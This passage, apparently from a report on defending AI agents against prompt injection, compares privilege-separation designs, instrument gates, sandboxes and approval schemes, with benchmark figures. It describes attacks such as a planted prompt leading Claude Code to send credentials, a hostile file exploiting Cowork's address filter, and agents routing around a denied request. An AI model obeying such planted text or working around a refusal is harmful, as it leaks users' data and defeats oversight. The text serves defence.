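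| Dual model | A privileged model handles untrusted text only by name | Untrusted text choosing tool calls | The quarantined model can return a false value |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Steps that are not in the program | Hostile text can change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | A hostile user's message shaping the reply | The message still determines what the agent looks up |

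The remaining risk is sometimes trivial. Suppose an agent finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, an attacker who plants a malicious file can only get that file classed as an invoice, which they could also have done by sending a fake invoice.

Most of the patterns assume that the user's request is safe. If a user copies hostile text from a website into the request, the model will base its plan on that text too. Context minimisation is the exception, and it helps mainly where the user may be the attacker. For example, if a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount, the chatbot can turn the message into a database query, delete the message from its context, and then write its quote from the query's results.

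Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined ten case studies. They found several patterns that suited an email and calendar assistant, but listed only the dual-model pattern for a software-engineering agent.

### The Rule of Two

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an unsupervised agent should lack at least one of three things: untrusted input, access to anything sensitive, or the power to act. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could be restricted in any of these ways. It could read messages only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send email only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

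The run-report agent has all three, since it reads a visitor's comment, has access to a laboratory instrument and can start a run. Meta would require a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The policy check in the example might qualify, because it is ordinary software and the visitor can't influence its rules.

An agent can also give up one ability before it gains another. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web, permanently loses its ability to communicate, and then opens internal systems. Alternatively, the agent can start a new session with an empty context, but that works only if its saved memory doesn't bring the hostile text back.

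The timing of such a switch matters. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used proof-checking software to analyse small model agents that follow a fixed plan. Dongol calls an agent secure if hostile text lets an attacker learn nothing more than they could from the same agent with a model that never obeys such text. For example, if an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who obtains the calendar with a hostile email hasn't caused a leak, because an ordinary meeting request would have worked too. Obtaining a password-reset code that way would be a leak if the assistant wouldn't otherwise have sent it.

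Dongol proved that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, the software has permanently removed every tool that hostile text could use. Removing a tool just before the agent opens a secret file is too late, because the agent may already have sent something else from its memory. The proof assumes that each successful injection causes a single tool call and that the attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.

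This guarantee has two limits that matter in a laboratory. It covers only leaks, so an unwanted instrument run that reveals nothing doesn't count as a failure. It also doesn't require the agent to be useful. Software that refused every tool call would satisfy it, as Dongol notes, so somebody has to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

### How many tasks does it cost?

Costa and colleagues' results show where the cost of privilege separation comes from. They tested an ordinary agent and FIDES, both using GPT-4o, on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, with and without policy checks and with no attacks.

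| Agent | Policy checks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary | On | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | On | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed about 84 percent of its tasks. Adding the policy checks cut this to 42 percent, and using FIDES with the checks raised it to 50 percent. In a separate test without the checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. This suggests that the policy check stops the attacks, while hiding data in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that the check would otherwise block.

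The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks, such as several banking tasks that asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, so newer models may lose fewer tasks.

The security result is probably somewhat better than a company would get. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face and must decide for itself which data an attacker could reach.

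Researchers published several more implementations in 2026, with very different drawbacks. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with its own design, which lets the part that reads untrusted text send short hints to the part that acts. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents Baya, a web agent that writes its whole program before it opens the website.

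| Design | Test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| Two agents, no hints | Repairing software, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | Repairing software, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
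| Baya | Using websites | 66.7% | 77.8% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL halved the number of completed tasks. Hu and colleagues had cut its retries for a faulty program from ten to three to save computing costs, but it had originally completed only about 35 percent of tasks. Part of the loss may come from missing documentation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. An ordinary agent can look at the output. Writing these descriptions is a modest job that a company needs to do once for each set of tools.

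The zero in the third row is less informative than it looks because the acting agent in that test had no way to learn which bug to fix. It could not read the bug report and got no messages from the agent that could.

Baya completed more tasks than the agents it was compared with, which suggests that separation doesn't have to make an agent less useful. The 66.7 percent in the table is for an agent that could use each website's programming interface as well as a browser. An agent with only a browser completed 55.1 percent. But for each website, Chow and colleagues had to list the available operations, document their quirks and write code for the missing ones by hand, and Baya can't perform an operation that isn't on the list. Baya also took an average of 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 seconds for the agent with the programming interface.

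Separation can also be fairly simple. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes splitting OpenClaw, the agent installed without users' permission in the Cline incident, into one agent that reads and another that acts. The researchers collected 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent running on GPT-5-mini. After the split, two of them (0.31 percent) still worked. None worked when the two agents also had to exchange messages in a structured format. With the structured format but no split, 14.18 percent worked. Because the attacks were selected for succeeding against the single agent, the test doesn't show how well the split agents would resist attacks designed for them.

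### Can anyone plan exploratory work in advance?

The main objection to these designs is that people often use agents because they don't yet know what needs doing. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to fix a program's failing tests. It can't know what to change until it has read the error messages, and each repair may produce new ones. A fixed plan can fail even on a simple task, such as getting last week's sales from a billing service. If the service has moved to a new address, the plan will fail every time.

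A plan can include branches for foreseeable problems, such as looking up the new address if the old one fails. But nobody can list every error in advance, and an attacker who controls what the agent reads may be able to choose which branch the agent follows. Permissions are also hard to specify in advance. An agent investigating a crash, for example, may discover halfway through that it needs a log file the policy doesn't cover.

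Published benchmarks make this problem look smaller than it is. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or policy, according to Xiang and colleagues. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis of WebArena, a set of website tasks, that found no such tasks. Costa and colleagues classed 5 to 44 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, depending on the setting, as data-dependent, a broader category that covers any task in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads. Many of those tasks need only a yes-or-no answer. These figures are weak evidence about work such as debugging a simulation or finding out why an experiment failed.

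There are several replies, and they give up different amounts of security.

One approach is to let the agent revise its plan, but with very limited information about what went wrong. *Kaer* (2026) starts with a minimal plan and changes it only when a step fails. The agent carrying out the step can report the failure only by choosing from a predefined list of conditions. In the billing example, it might report that the address no longer exists, but it couldn't pass on a message suggesting a new one. Baya similarly returns restricted error reports to the model that wrote the program. An attacker can still trigger a new plan by causing a failure, but has little influence over what the new plan contains.

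Another approach is to plan the branches in advance and restrict each one. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which commits to a branching plan and rules for the data each branch may use before it starts. An attacker who steers the agent into a different branch is still bound by that branch's rules. COBRA needs a list of the operations a website offers, and its automatically generated lists were complete for only about 70 percent of the tasks in two tests, so people would have to fill in the rest.

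Twin Agent goes further and lets some free text through. In the software-repair test, one agent read the bug report, which a stranger could have written, and sent hints of up to 100 characters to a second agent that could change the code. Hu and colleagues assume that a successful attack on a strong model is hard to fit into so short a message, especially when a classifier also screens the hints. They tested this with an adaptive attack that made the reading agent forward whatever hint the attacker wanted. The acting agent then did something harmful in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7 percent. When they reran those 11 cases five times each, none of the attacks succeeded, so the failures seem to have been partly due to chance. This is a good result for an agent that still does its job at about twice the usual cost, but like the low attack success rates discussed in the previous section, it doesn't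 guarantee safety. The acting agent also reads the project's code directly, so the design doesn't protect it from hostile text there.

Xiang and colleagues would also let a model judge whether a change of plan makes sense. The model would see only a structured description of the proposed change, never the web page or error message that prompted it. They accept that this rules out a complete formal guarantee, and argue that the realistic aim is to defeat easy attacks and make the rest harder. They point out that human assistants also occasionally fall for forged emails. That standard seems reasonable for an office agent, but weak for an agent that can damage an instrument.

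Laboratories can often avoid the choice by splitting the work. Suppose a scientist wants to know why run 7 failed. One agent can read the report, the logs and anything else, as long as it can't start a run, change a record or send data out. It gives the scientist a diagnosis. If the scientist then decides to repeat the run with a longer warm-up, a separated agent can plan it as a new request without opening the report. No text in the report can start the instrument, but the process takes some of the scientist's time, and a false diagnosis could still mislead them.

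Some requests don't give the agent enough information to plan its actions in advance, such as the manager's instruction to "sort out whatever the caterer needs". Chow and colleagues accept that a plan-first design can't support such requests. The lunch agent could handle a narrower version, in which a quarantined model classifies the caterer's message as asking for a headcount, a delivery time or something else. The agent would answer the first two from the manager's own records and pass anything else to the manager.

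## What can be enforced at the instrument, the scheduler and the account?

A laboratory or company that buys a finished agent may not be able to rebuild it with privilege separation, but it can restrict the equipment and accounts the agent uses. For example, a spending limit on the ordering account could block both the lunch agent's doubled order and a manager's order with an accidental extra zero.

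Limits enforced at the instrument, the scheduler or the account still hold when the model has been misled, because other software or hardware applies them. But they check only whether an action is allowed, so a harmful action within the limits still goes through.

### Limits on the instrument

The simplest limit an instrument driver can enforce is a range of allowed settings. If the driver accepts heater settings from 4 to 60 degrees, it rejects a request for 200 before it reaches the heater. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) pilots, reports that the driver's limits kept an agent from turning up a microscope's laser high enough to bleach the sample.

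An interlock blocks an action unless a condition is met. For example, it can keep a centrifuge from spinning while its lid is open. An emergency stop halts the equipment at the press of a button. Manufacturers can wire both into the machine, so they work even if the computer sending the commands has crashed or an attacker controls it. A limit in a driver is only as safe as the computer that runs it, and an agent that can edit the driver's settings may be able to remove the limit. Anolis' *Safety Operations Guide*, which covers a small open-source program for controlling hardware, warns that software controls do not replace interlocks or emergency stops.

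The quantum-computing company QuEra used both kinds of protection when it left an agent in charge of about $700,000 of laser equipment overnight. It says the hardware interface enforced the limits, interlocks and emergency stops independently of the model. A manufacturer that let a model decide what was safe would have a weaker control. It might also face more paperwork, because the EU's Machinery Regulation starts to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027, according to TNW.

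Read-only access is a weaker safeguard for an instrument than for a database. Reading a temperature the machine already records changes nothing, but starting a new measurement may use up material or expose a delicate specimen to light. A laboratory therefore has to sort commands by their physical effects rather than by their labels in the software.

### The Carnegie Mellon pilot

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested their MHS setup with an agent that operated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras across three computers with incompatible software. They deliberately caused six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved, according to noze.

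This is a good result, but the test was small. A system that missed a third of all faults would still block all six faults in a random sample about 9 percent of the time. The faults also resembled ordinary accidents that a camera or status check can reveal, and nobody tried to mislead the agent.

The agent then ran a dose-response experiment, which measures how an effect changes with the concentration of a substance. The researchers used a coloured dye in place of a drug. The agent prepared a series of dilutions starting at 200 micrograms per millilitre, but the strongest samples saturated the reading and the curve fitted the data poorly (R² was below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). The agent discarded the plate, took a fresh one, lowered the top concentration to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran the experiment again. This time the curve fitted well, and the agent accepted the result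 without any human intervention during the process.

The researchers had designed the workflow to let the agent make this decision, and an expert would probably have made the same one. But the checks that blocked the six faults did not apply to it. Moving a plate to the waste is normal for a robot arm, and 100 micrograms per millilitre is a normal concentration. If the readings had been false, the agent could have thrown away a good plate and changed a sound experiment while every device stayed within its limits.

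*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* distinguishes between permission to judge a measurement, permission to use up a fresh plate and permission to change the experiment. Carnegie Mellon's published account does not explain who set those boundaries or when the agent would have had to ask. The essay recommends approving a procedure and a materials budget in advance, and referring any significant departure to a person.

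Ordinary software could enforce part of this. A limit of one plate would have forced the agent to stop after the first curve and report the problem. The laboratory could also limit each setting to the range approved for that experiment, which is usually much narrower than the range the machine can withstand. However, these limits cannot establish whether a curve means what the scientist thinks it means. Tetsuwan Scientific, another company in the pilots, measured 9,143 dispenses to study how precisely its equipment transferred liquid. About a third of the variation came from evaporation at the edges of the plates rather than from the pipetting equipment.

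### A gate for code the agent writes

A simple range check is harder to apply when the agent writes its own programs, because a short program can produce a long sequence of operations. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a solution for experiments on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields. (ARTIQ is control software for such experiments.) They assume that the agent is not malicious but may make mistakes or read hostile text in a log or error message.

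At Duke University, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and could reach the equipment only through a gate, a program that forwards approved tool calls. Each call needs a token tied to its exact contents. When the agent submits a script, the gate first searches it for forbidden code, such as commands that would run other programs on the host computer. It then runs the script in a simulator on a separate computer and lists every operation the script would perform. If all the frequencies, voltages and pulses are within the operator's limits for each device, the gate issues a token that works once; otherwise, it blocks the script. Sensitive actions, and scripts the simulator cannot assess, need a token from a person.

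The researchers kept the most hazardous equipment out of the agent's control. The gate rejects any script that operates a certain gas valve. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap isn't connected to the agent, which is safer because a mistake in the gate can't give the agent access to it.

The simulator assumes that the light detector always counts zero photons, so when a script's later steps depend on a measurement, it follows only one path. The gate rejects such scripts when it detects them. The calibrations at Duke did not need such scripts, but an experiment that adjusts to its own readings during a run would.

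Wang, Qi and colleagues then attacked the gate themselves, using a second system at the University of Maryland. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the National Quantum Laboratory (QLab), describes this as a live ion experiment. According to their paper, however, the control hardware was live but there was no signal from any ions.

The researchers tested the gate on 1,932 scripts, which seem to include 631 ordinary calibration scripts, and ran about 250 more tests on its internal parts. The gate rejected every script that plainly exceeded a configured limit and approved all 631 ordinary scripts. This compares well with text classifiers, which cannot avoid some false alarms. The gate does not use a language model to make decisions, so persuasive wording has no effect on it.

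Some scripts that should not have passed did. The paper reports three open gaps:

- The search for forbidden code can miss an operation written in an unfamiliar form.
- The simulator does not reproduce every feature of the devices.
- A separate tool can run a file that the agent has written before the gate reviews it.

The researchers plan to accept only constructs on an approved list, improve the simulator and close the separate route, but had not done so when they published in June 2026. The paper also seems to contradict itself about devices for which the operator has set no limits. In its description of the design, the gate blocks them and asks a person, but in its list of the gate's boundaries, the gate lets them pass. The code is public, so a laboratory considering the gate can check which is correct.

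Wang, Qi and colleagues state that the gate protects only the hardware. A script can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment.

### Limits that depend on the current state

A fixed range is sometimes too crude. Heating at full power may be safe for a cold sample but dangerous for one near its temperature limit. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a proposed safety framework for automated laboratories, would adjust the allowed range continuously using a method from control theory.

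Engineers define a function *h* that is positive when the equipment is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a heater that must not exceed 80 degrees, *h* could be 80 − *T*, where *T* is the temperature. The controller then limits how fast *h* can fall by keeping its rate of change at or above −γ*h*, where γ is a constant the engineers choose. If the controller can always meet this condition, *h* is called a control barrier function, and equipment that starts in the safe region stays there.

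For the heater, the condition limits the rate of temperature rise to γ(80 − *T*). If γ is 0.1 per minute, the heater may warm by up to 4 degrees a minute at 40 degrees, 1 degree at 70, and not at all at 80. When the agent asks for faster heating, the controller applies the closest setting that meets the condition, so the experiment can continue.

The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the heater and a true value of *T*. If the sensor reads 40 degrees when the sample is at 78, the controller will allow warming of 4 degrees a minute instead of 0.2. This method therefore needs an independent probe, which also protects against false data.

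The framework also handles each physical operation like a database transaction. The software records the request, locks the equipment so that no other process can use it, simulates the operation and checks the result against the limits. It runs the operation only after these steps, then confirms that the equipment reached the intended state. Unlike a database, a laboratory cannot undo a half-finished operation such as mixing two liquids, so most of the protection has to come from the checks before anything moves.

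*Safe-SDL* is mainly a proposal. Its evidence is largely existing systems that use parts of the approach, and benchmarks in which language models fail to recognise laboratory hazards. In its most detailed example, a simulation predicts that adding a catalyst all at once would overheat a reactor, the software rejects the command, and the agent plans a slower addition. One example can't show how often the checks would fail. There is better evidence for the Duke gate, though it does less, because its builders attacked it and published what got through.

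### What MHS has not published

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of MHS mentions safety limits that the driver enforces, but does not explain how a device checks which agent is connecting to it, who can grant or withdraw access, or what records the driver keeps. A laboratory needs to know these things before it lets agents find an instrument over a network. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic MHS Gives AI Agents Control of Machines*, raised questions about permissions and monitoring the day after the launch. That week, noze noted that there was also no conformance suite, meaning a set of tests to show whether a manufacturer's driver meets the standard.

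Anthropic says it will use the preview to build further safety evaluations with its partners and will publish guidance on safe deployment when it open-sources the standard. None of the missing details seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

In the meantime, a laboratory could put its own gate in front of an instrument. The Duke gate can cover any device with an MCP server, but a person has to issue the tokens for devices the simulator does not include.

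### Limits on computing jobs

A cluster's permission checks can't distinguish a hijacked agent from the researcher whose account it uses, but the scheduler can limit how much computing the agent can waste. In Slurm, administrators can cap how many jobs a user has queued or running, how many processors each job gets, how long it may run, and how much computing time an account may use in total.

The cap on total processor time does the most to protect the allocation. Suppose a research group has 50,000 processor-hours for the year and gives its agent a separate budget of 500. If the agent gets stuck resubmitting a failing job, or follows hostile text in a log, it can waste at most 1 percent of the year's allocation. A cap on simultaneous jobs would not be enough by itself, because an agent limited to ten 16-processor jobs at a time could still use 3,840 processor-hours in a day.

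Groups that rent computers from a cloud company need a similar limit on spending. They should check that the limit stops new work, because a budget alert that only sends an email lets charges continue until somebody reads it.

A separate project account may not limit which files an agent can open, because a cluster has two kinds of account. The scheduler account determines which project's computing time a job uses, while the user account determines which files the job can open. In Jie Li's example, a hijacked agent moves from project A into project B. Running the agent's jobs under project A's scheduler account would protect project B's computing time but not its files, because the agent would still use the researcher's user account. To protect the files, the centre would have to give the agent its own user account with access only to project A.

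An agent's permissions can be narrower than access to a whole project. An agent investigating one failed job needs to read that job's folder and perhaps resubmit the job once. A small program could hold the login and offer the agent only those two operations. It could also refuse to resubmit the job more than once, as the policy check did in the earlier example of the repeated instrument run.

This works only if the agent has no other way in. A tool that checks job requests, like the optional one supplied with ASCEND, does not stop an agent that can also type commands over the researcher's open connection. At Duke, the agent reaches the gate through a channel that does not let it open a command line or pass on the user's login. A computing centre could restrict an agent's connection similarly.

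Even a narrow permission leaves the contents of the job unchecked. If an input file contains the wrong temperature, the scheduler will still run the simulation, and the job will still fit within the budget.

### Credentials and read-only access

In company systems, what an agent can access depends on its credentials, the passwords or tokens that let it use an email account or database. A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours. Cline's stolen publishing credential still worked about two weeks after the suspected theft. A one-hour credential would have been useless by then, unless the thief could obtain a new one. But expiry does little to stop an attacker who misleads an agent during its session, because the agent is already using a valid credential.

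Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company combines short-lived credentials with other limits. In Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The agent's working environment gets a single-session token with reduced permissions, which can be revoked without locking the user out.

Read-only access is a sensible default because most questions about company data don't require changing it. Anthropic notes that companies can use an agent with read-only database access much more widely than one that can change live data. But an agent that reads confidential material also needs limits on where it can send information, as the Microsoft 365 Copilot case showed.

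### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

Anthropic's three main agent products use different sandboxes to limit which files and connections the agent's code can reach.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Which files the code can change |
|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Temporary files that last for one session |
| Claude Code | A sandbox on the user's computer, with no network access by default | Files in the project folder |
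| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) on the user's computer | Files in folders the user has shared with it |

Cowork can also share a folder as read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. In Claude Code, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 percent, because most of the agent's actions could no longer harm anything outside the project.

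These limits apply to the code the agent runs on the computer, not to what a connector does elsewhere. An agent with write access to a customer database can still alter it from inside a perfect sandbox. Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. The company now treats them like any other software the user installs and lets administrators decide which to allow.

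Anthropic reported an internal exercise from February 2026 in which one of its researchers persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions but included one to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

Anthropic's classifiers evaluate actions partly by what the user asked for, so they had nothing suspicious to detect in this direct prompt injection. A sandbox that blocked the outgoing message, or kept the agent away from the credentials, would have stopped the leak however the prompt was worded.

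Another failure occurred even though Cowork could connect only to approved addresses. These included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Someone outside the company reported that a hostile file in the user's shared folder could make the agent upload other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by also requiring each request to carry the session's own token, so the filter now rejects uploads to anyone else's account.

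The same weakness could affect any company that approves a whole file-sharing or email service, since an attacker can have an account there too. Salesforce's list of approved web addresses is a useful fix for ForcedLeak, but its safety depends on what outsiders can do at those addresses.

In three other flaws, reported between mid-2025 and January 2026, Claude Code read some of a project's settings before asking users whether they trusted the project folder. Anyone who could add a settings file to a project could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who downloaded and opened the project. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading such files.

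Isolation can also interfere with a company's other defences. The security software that many companies use to monitor each computer for intrusions cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export the agent's event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software held up in all its products, and that the failures were in parts it had built itself. This is a reason to prefer well-tested tools and to be cautious about new gates for laboratories, including the one at Duke, because few people have attacked them yet.

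Anthropic describes containment as only one part of securing an agent. For governance and monitoring, it refers readers to April 2026 guidance on adopting agentic AI from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the UK's NCSC. The guidance has a wider scope than the controls described here. A sandbox can stop an agent from reaching the payroll system, but somebody still has to decide whether the company should use an agent for payroll and who is responsible for it.

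Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests that the answer may be a mixture. On a shared cluster, the case for a separate identity seems strong, because a researcher's account often has access to several projects and an agent usually needs only one.

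## What do human approval, records and reversibility add?

If the lunch agent's account has a limit of 40 lunches, an order for 38 will go through even when only 30 people are coming. The manager could catch the mistake by checking the order before it is placed. If the manager misses it, a good record would help explain what went wrong, and a free cancellation period would leave time to fix it.

### What should an approval request show?

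If the lunch agent asks only "Place the catering order?", the manager has to guess what a yes would do. A better request would show the exact action (order 38 lunches), its target (the caterer and the delivery address), its effect (a charge of $456 and eight more lunches than people) and the source of each value. The source is the most useful detail against prompt injection, because an order for 38 lunches looks normal until the manager sees that the number came from the caterer.

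Real approval requests often don't say what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and links 31 of them to uninformative approval requests. For example, a request might show a command that runs a setup script but not what the script will do, so anyone who approves the command also approves whatever code is in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should also show whether the user can undo the action. The manager could then approve a cancellable order quickly and spend longer on a non-refundable one.

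Ordinary software should fill in these details from the tool call and the original records, because a misled agent's summary is weak evidence. If the agent has mistaken the caterer for the finance director, it will tell the manager that the finance director asked for 38 lunches, and the manager may approve the order because of the same error. Claude Code similarly described a stranger's package as "suggested by maintainer". The wording of a request can also push people towards approving it, so *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested requests that describe an action without recommending it.

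An approval should cover only what the person saw. Otherwise, a manager could approve thirty lunches and the agent could order sixty. The Duke University gate's single-use tokens prevent this, but Wang and colleagues also let an operator approve several repeats, and that permission lasts across sessions until somebody revokes it. The gate also stores approvals for scripts that have passed its simulation. If the operator later tightens the limits, an old script can still run until the operator cancels its stored approval. Tools that change after a user has approved them create a similar problem.

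### How often do people say yes?

Users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's May 2026 post on containing its agents. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, puts the figure at 97 percent. Both figures describe ordinary use, not tests with planted attacks.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer will still approve 99.9 percent of all requests. A more useful measure would be the share of harmful requests that people reject.

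Other evidence does point to fatigue, though. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that stops asking after ten approvals may therefore remove a check the user still wanted.

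Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Relying on interruption makes sense when a mistake takes time to develop, such as an agent gradually rewriting the wrong part of a program. It's little use against a hostile email that makes the agent send a file, because the file will be sent before anyone can interrupt.

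Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two main alternatives that people tired of approving requests have had. They can put the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs new configuration for each ability they add, or they can turn off permission requests, which is unsafe in most situations. Auto mode uses classifiers instead, and catches about 83 percent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

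Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company has an interest in agents that run longer without interruption. A tired reviewer is also easy to outperform, but may be the realistic alternative for many users.

An agent may also work around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that developers design agents to look for another route after a user denies a request. This is helpful if the user denies access to a confidential file and the agent can finish its task without it. But if the manager refuses an order for sixty lunches because it is too much food, the agent might place two orders for thirty. A daily cap on the number of lunches would stop this.

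### QuEra's agent, waiting overnight

QuEra's quantum computers use lasers to control atoms, and each laser must stay locked to an exact frequency. When a disturbance breaks the lock, the machine stops. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an expert needed 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock and sometimes had to drive to the laboratory at night. Four specialists had spent two to three weeks writing an automatic recovery script, but it handled only the failures they had thought of. It worked 58 percent of the time, according to noze.

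QuEra gave the same problem to Claude on a dedicated test system. The agent proposed a recovery method, tried it on the laser, read the results and revised the method, repeating this cycle hundreds of times overnight. The resulting script restored the correct frequency in 695 of 700 trials, usually within seconds. All five failures had the same cause in the equipment, and the script did not report success in any of them. The laser also lost its frequency spontaneously 43 times during the pilot, and the script recovered it every time.

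According to a QuEra press release (2026), engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. They must have reviewed much of the work afterwards, since nobody was there overnight. The laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov more than once stopped the agent from pursuing an idea that looked right but was wrong. An expert who watches the direction of the work can catch such errors, which would be hard to spot in a request to change one setting.

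noze relays a less flattering detail from QuEra's account. The agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments sat paused all night because nobody was there to answer. QuEra preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. That seems right for a laser on a test bench, where waiting costs a night's work.

However, the agent itself decided when to stop and request approval. Hostile text might cause the model to treat a risky action as routine and proceed without asking. If a laboratory wants a person to approve a particular action first, ordinary software has to block that action until the person approves it.

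Approving every action would also have made the pilot impractical. In a second task, the agent adjusted twelve settings to make the laser steadier and ran about 12,500 evaluations. A person approving one a minute would have needed almost nine days without a break. Instead, the software detected and reversed every setting that broke the lock. During a final test of about 19 hours, the lock never dropped, whereas it had dropped 1.6 times an hour before.

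### When should the agent ask?

The University of Washington's agent supervises qPCR, a procedure that copies DNA through repeated heating and cooling while an instrument measures the amount. Anthropic's short summary describes the agent as halting the procedure at the right moment. In the fuller account in *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, the agent watches the curve of these measurements and asks the researcher whether to stop or continue. If the researcher chooses to stop, the agent ends the reaction and has the instrument hold the sample at 4 °C.

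This is a good use of a person's attention because the agent does the tedious monitoring and the researcher answers one question when the answer matters. The researcher can look at the curve instead of relying on the agent's description, although a false curve would mislead them both.

The laboratory still has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. QuEra's experiment could wait until morning, but a reaction may keep running in the meantime. A safe default might be to stop the experiment and cool the sample after a few minutes without an answer, if the researchers have agreed beforehand that this would preserve it.

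Frequent approval requests give a person more chances to catch an error but less time to review each request. Spending ten seconds on each of 200 requests takes about 33 minutes. The same time allows more than five minutes on each of six requests, enough to open the original email or compare two measurements.

Fewer requests also mean each approval covers more. A researcher who approves "clean up the failed jobs" may be permitting hundreds of deletions, and an attacker can exploit that breadth. Approving a procedure and a budget in advance, as discussed for Carnegie Mellon's agent, is a reasonable compromise if the agent must also ask before doing anything irreversible. But these rules are hard to set beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, which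 found that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

### What should a record contain?

Suppose a scientist asked an agent to repeat failed run 7, but the agent repeated run 9. An investigator would need several kinds of evidence to find out why.

| What to record | Example | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| The original task | "Repeat the failed run once" | Whether the agent went beyond its task |
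| Sources the agent read | The overnight report, including a visitor's comment | Whether outside text could have misled it |
| Tool calls and responses | The request for run 9, its settings and the reply | What the agent asked for and when |
| Device state | Temperature, calibration and sample position, before and after | What the instrument did |
| Approvals | Who approved run 9 and exactly what they saw | Whether that person could have noticed the error |

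*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* also proposes keeping records of sample identities, software versions and later changes to the analysis. Researchers need these to judge whether a result is valid, even if there was no attack.

Anthropic notes that a misled agent's tool calls look authorized, so recording the calls alone is not enough. Saving the tool responses too gives an investigator a chance to find the hostile text.

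Saved text needs careful handling because another agent might read it. After Anthropic's internal exercise with a hostile prompt, staff shared the prompt in a Slack discussion, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

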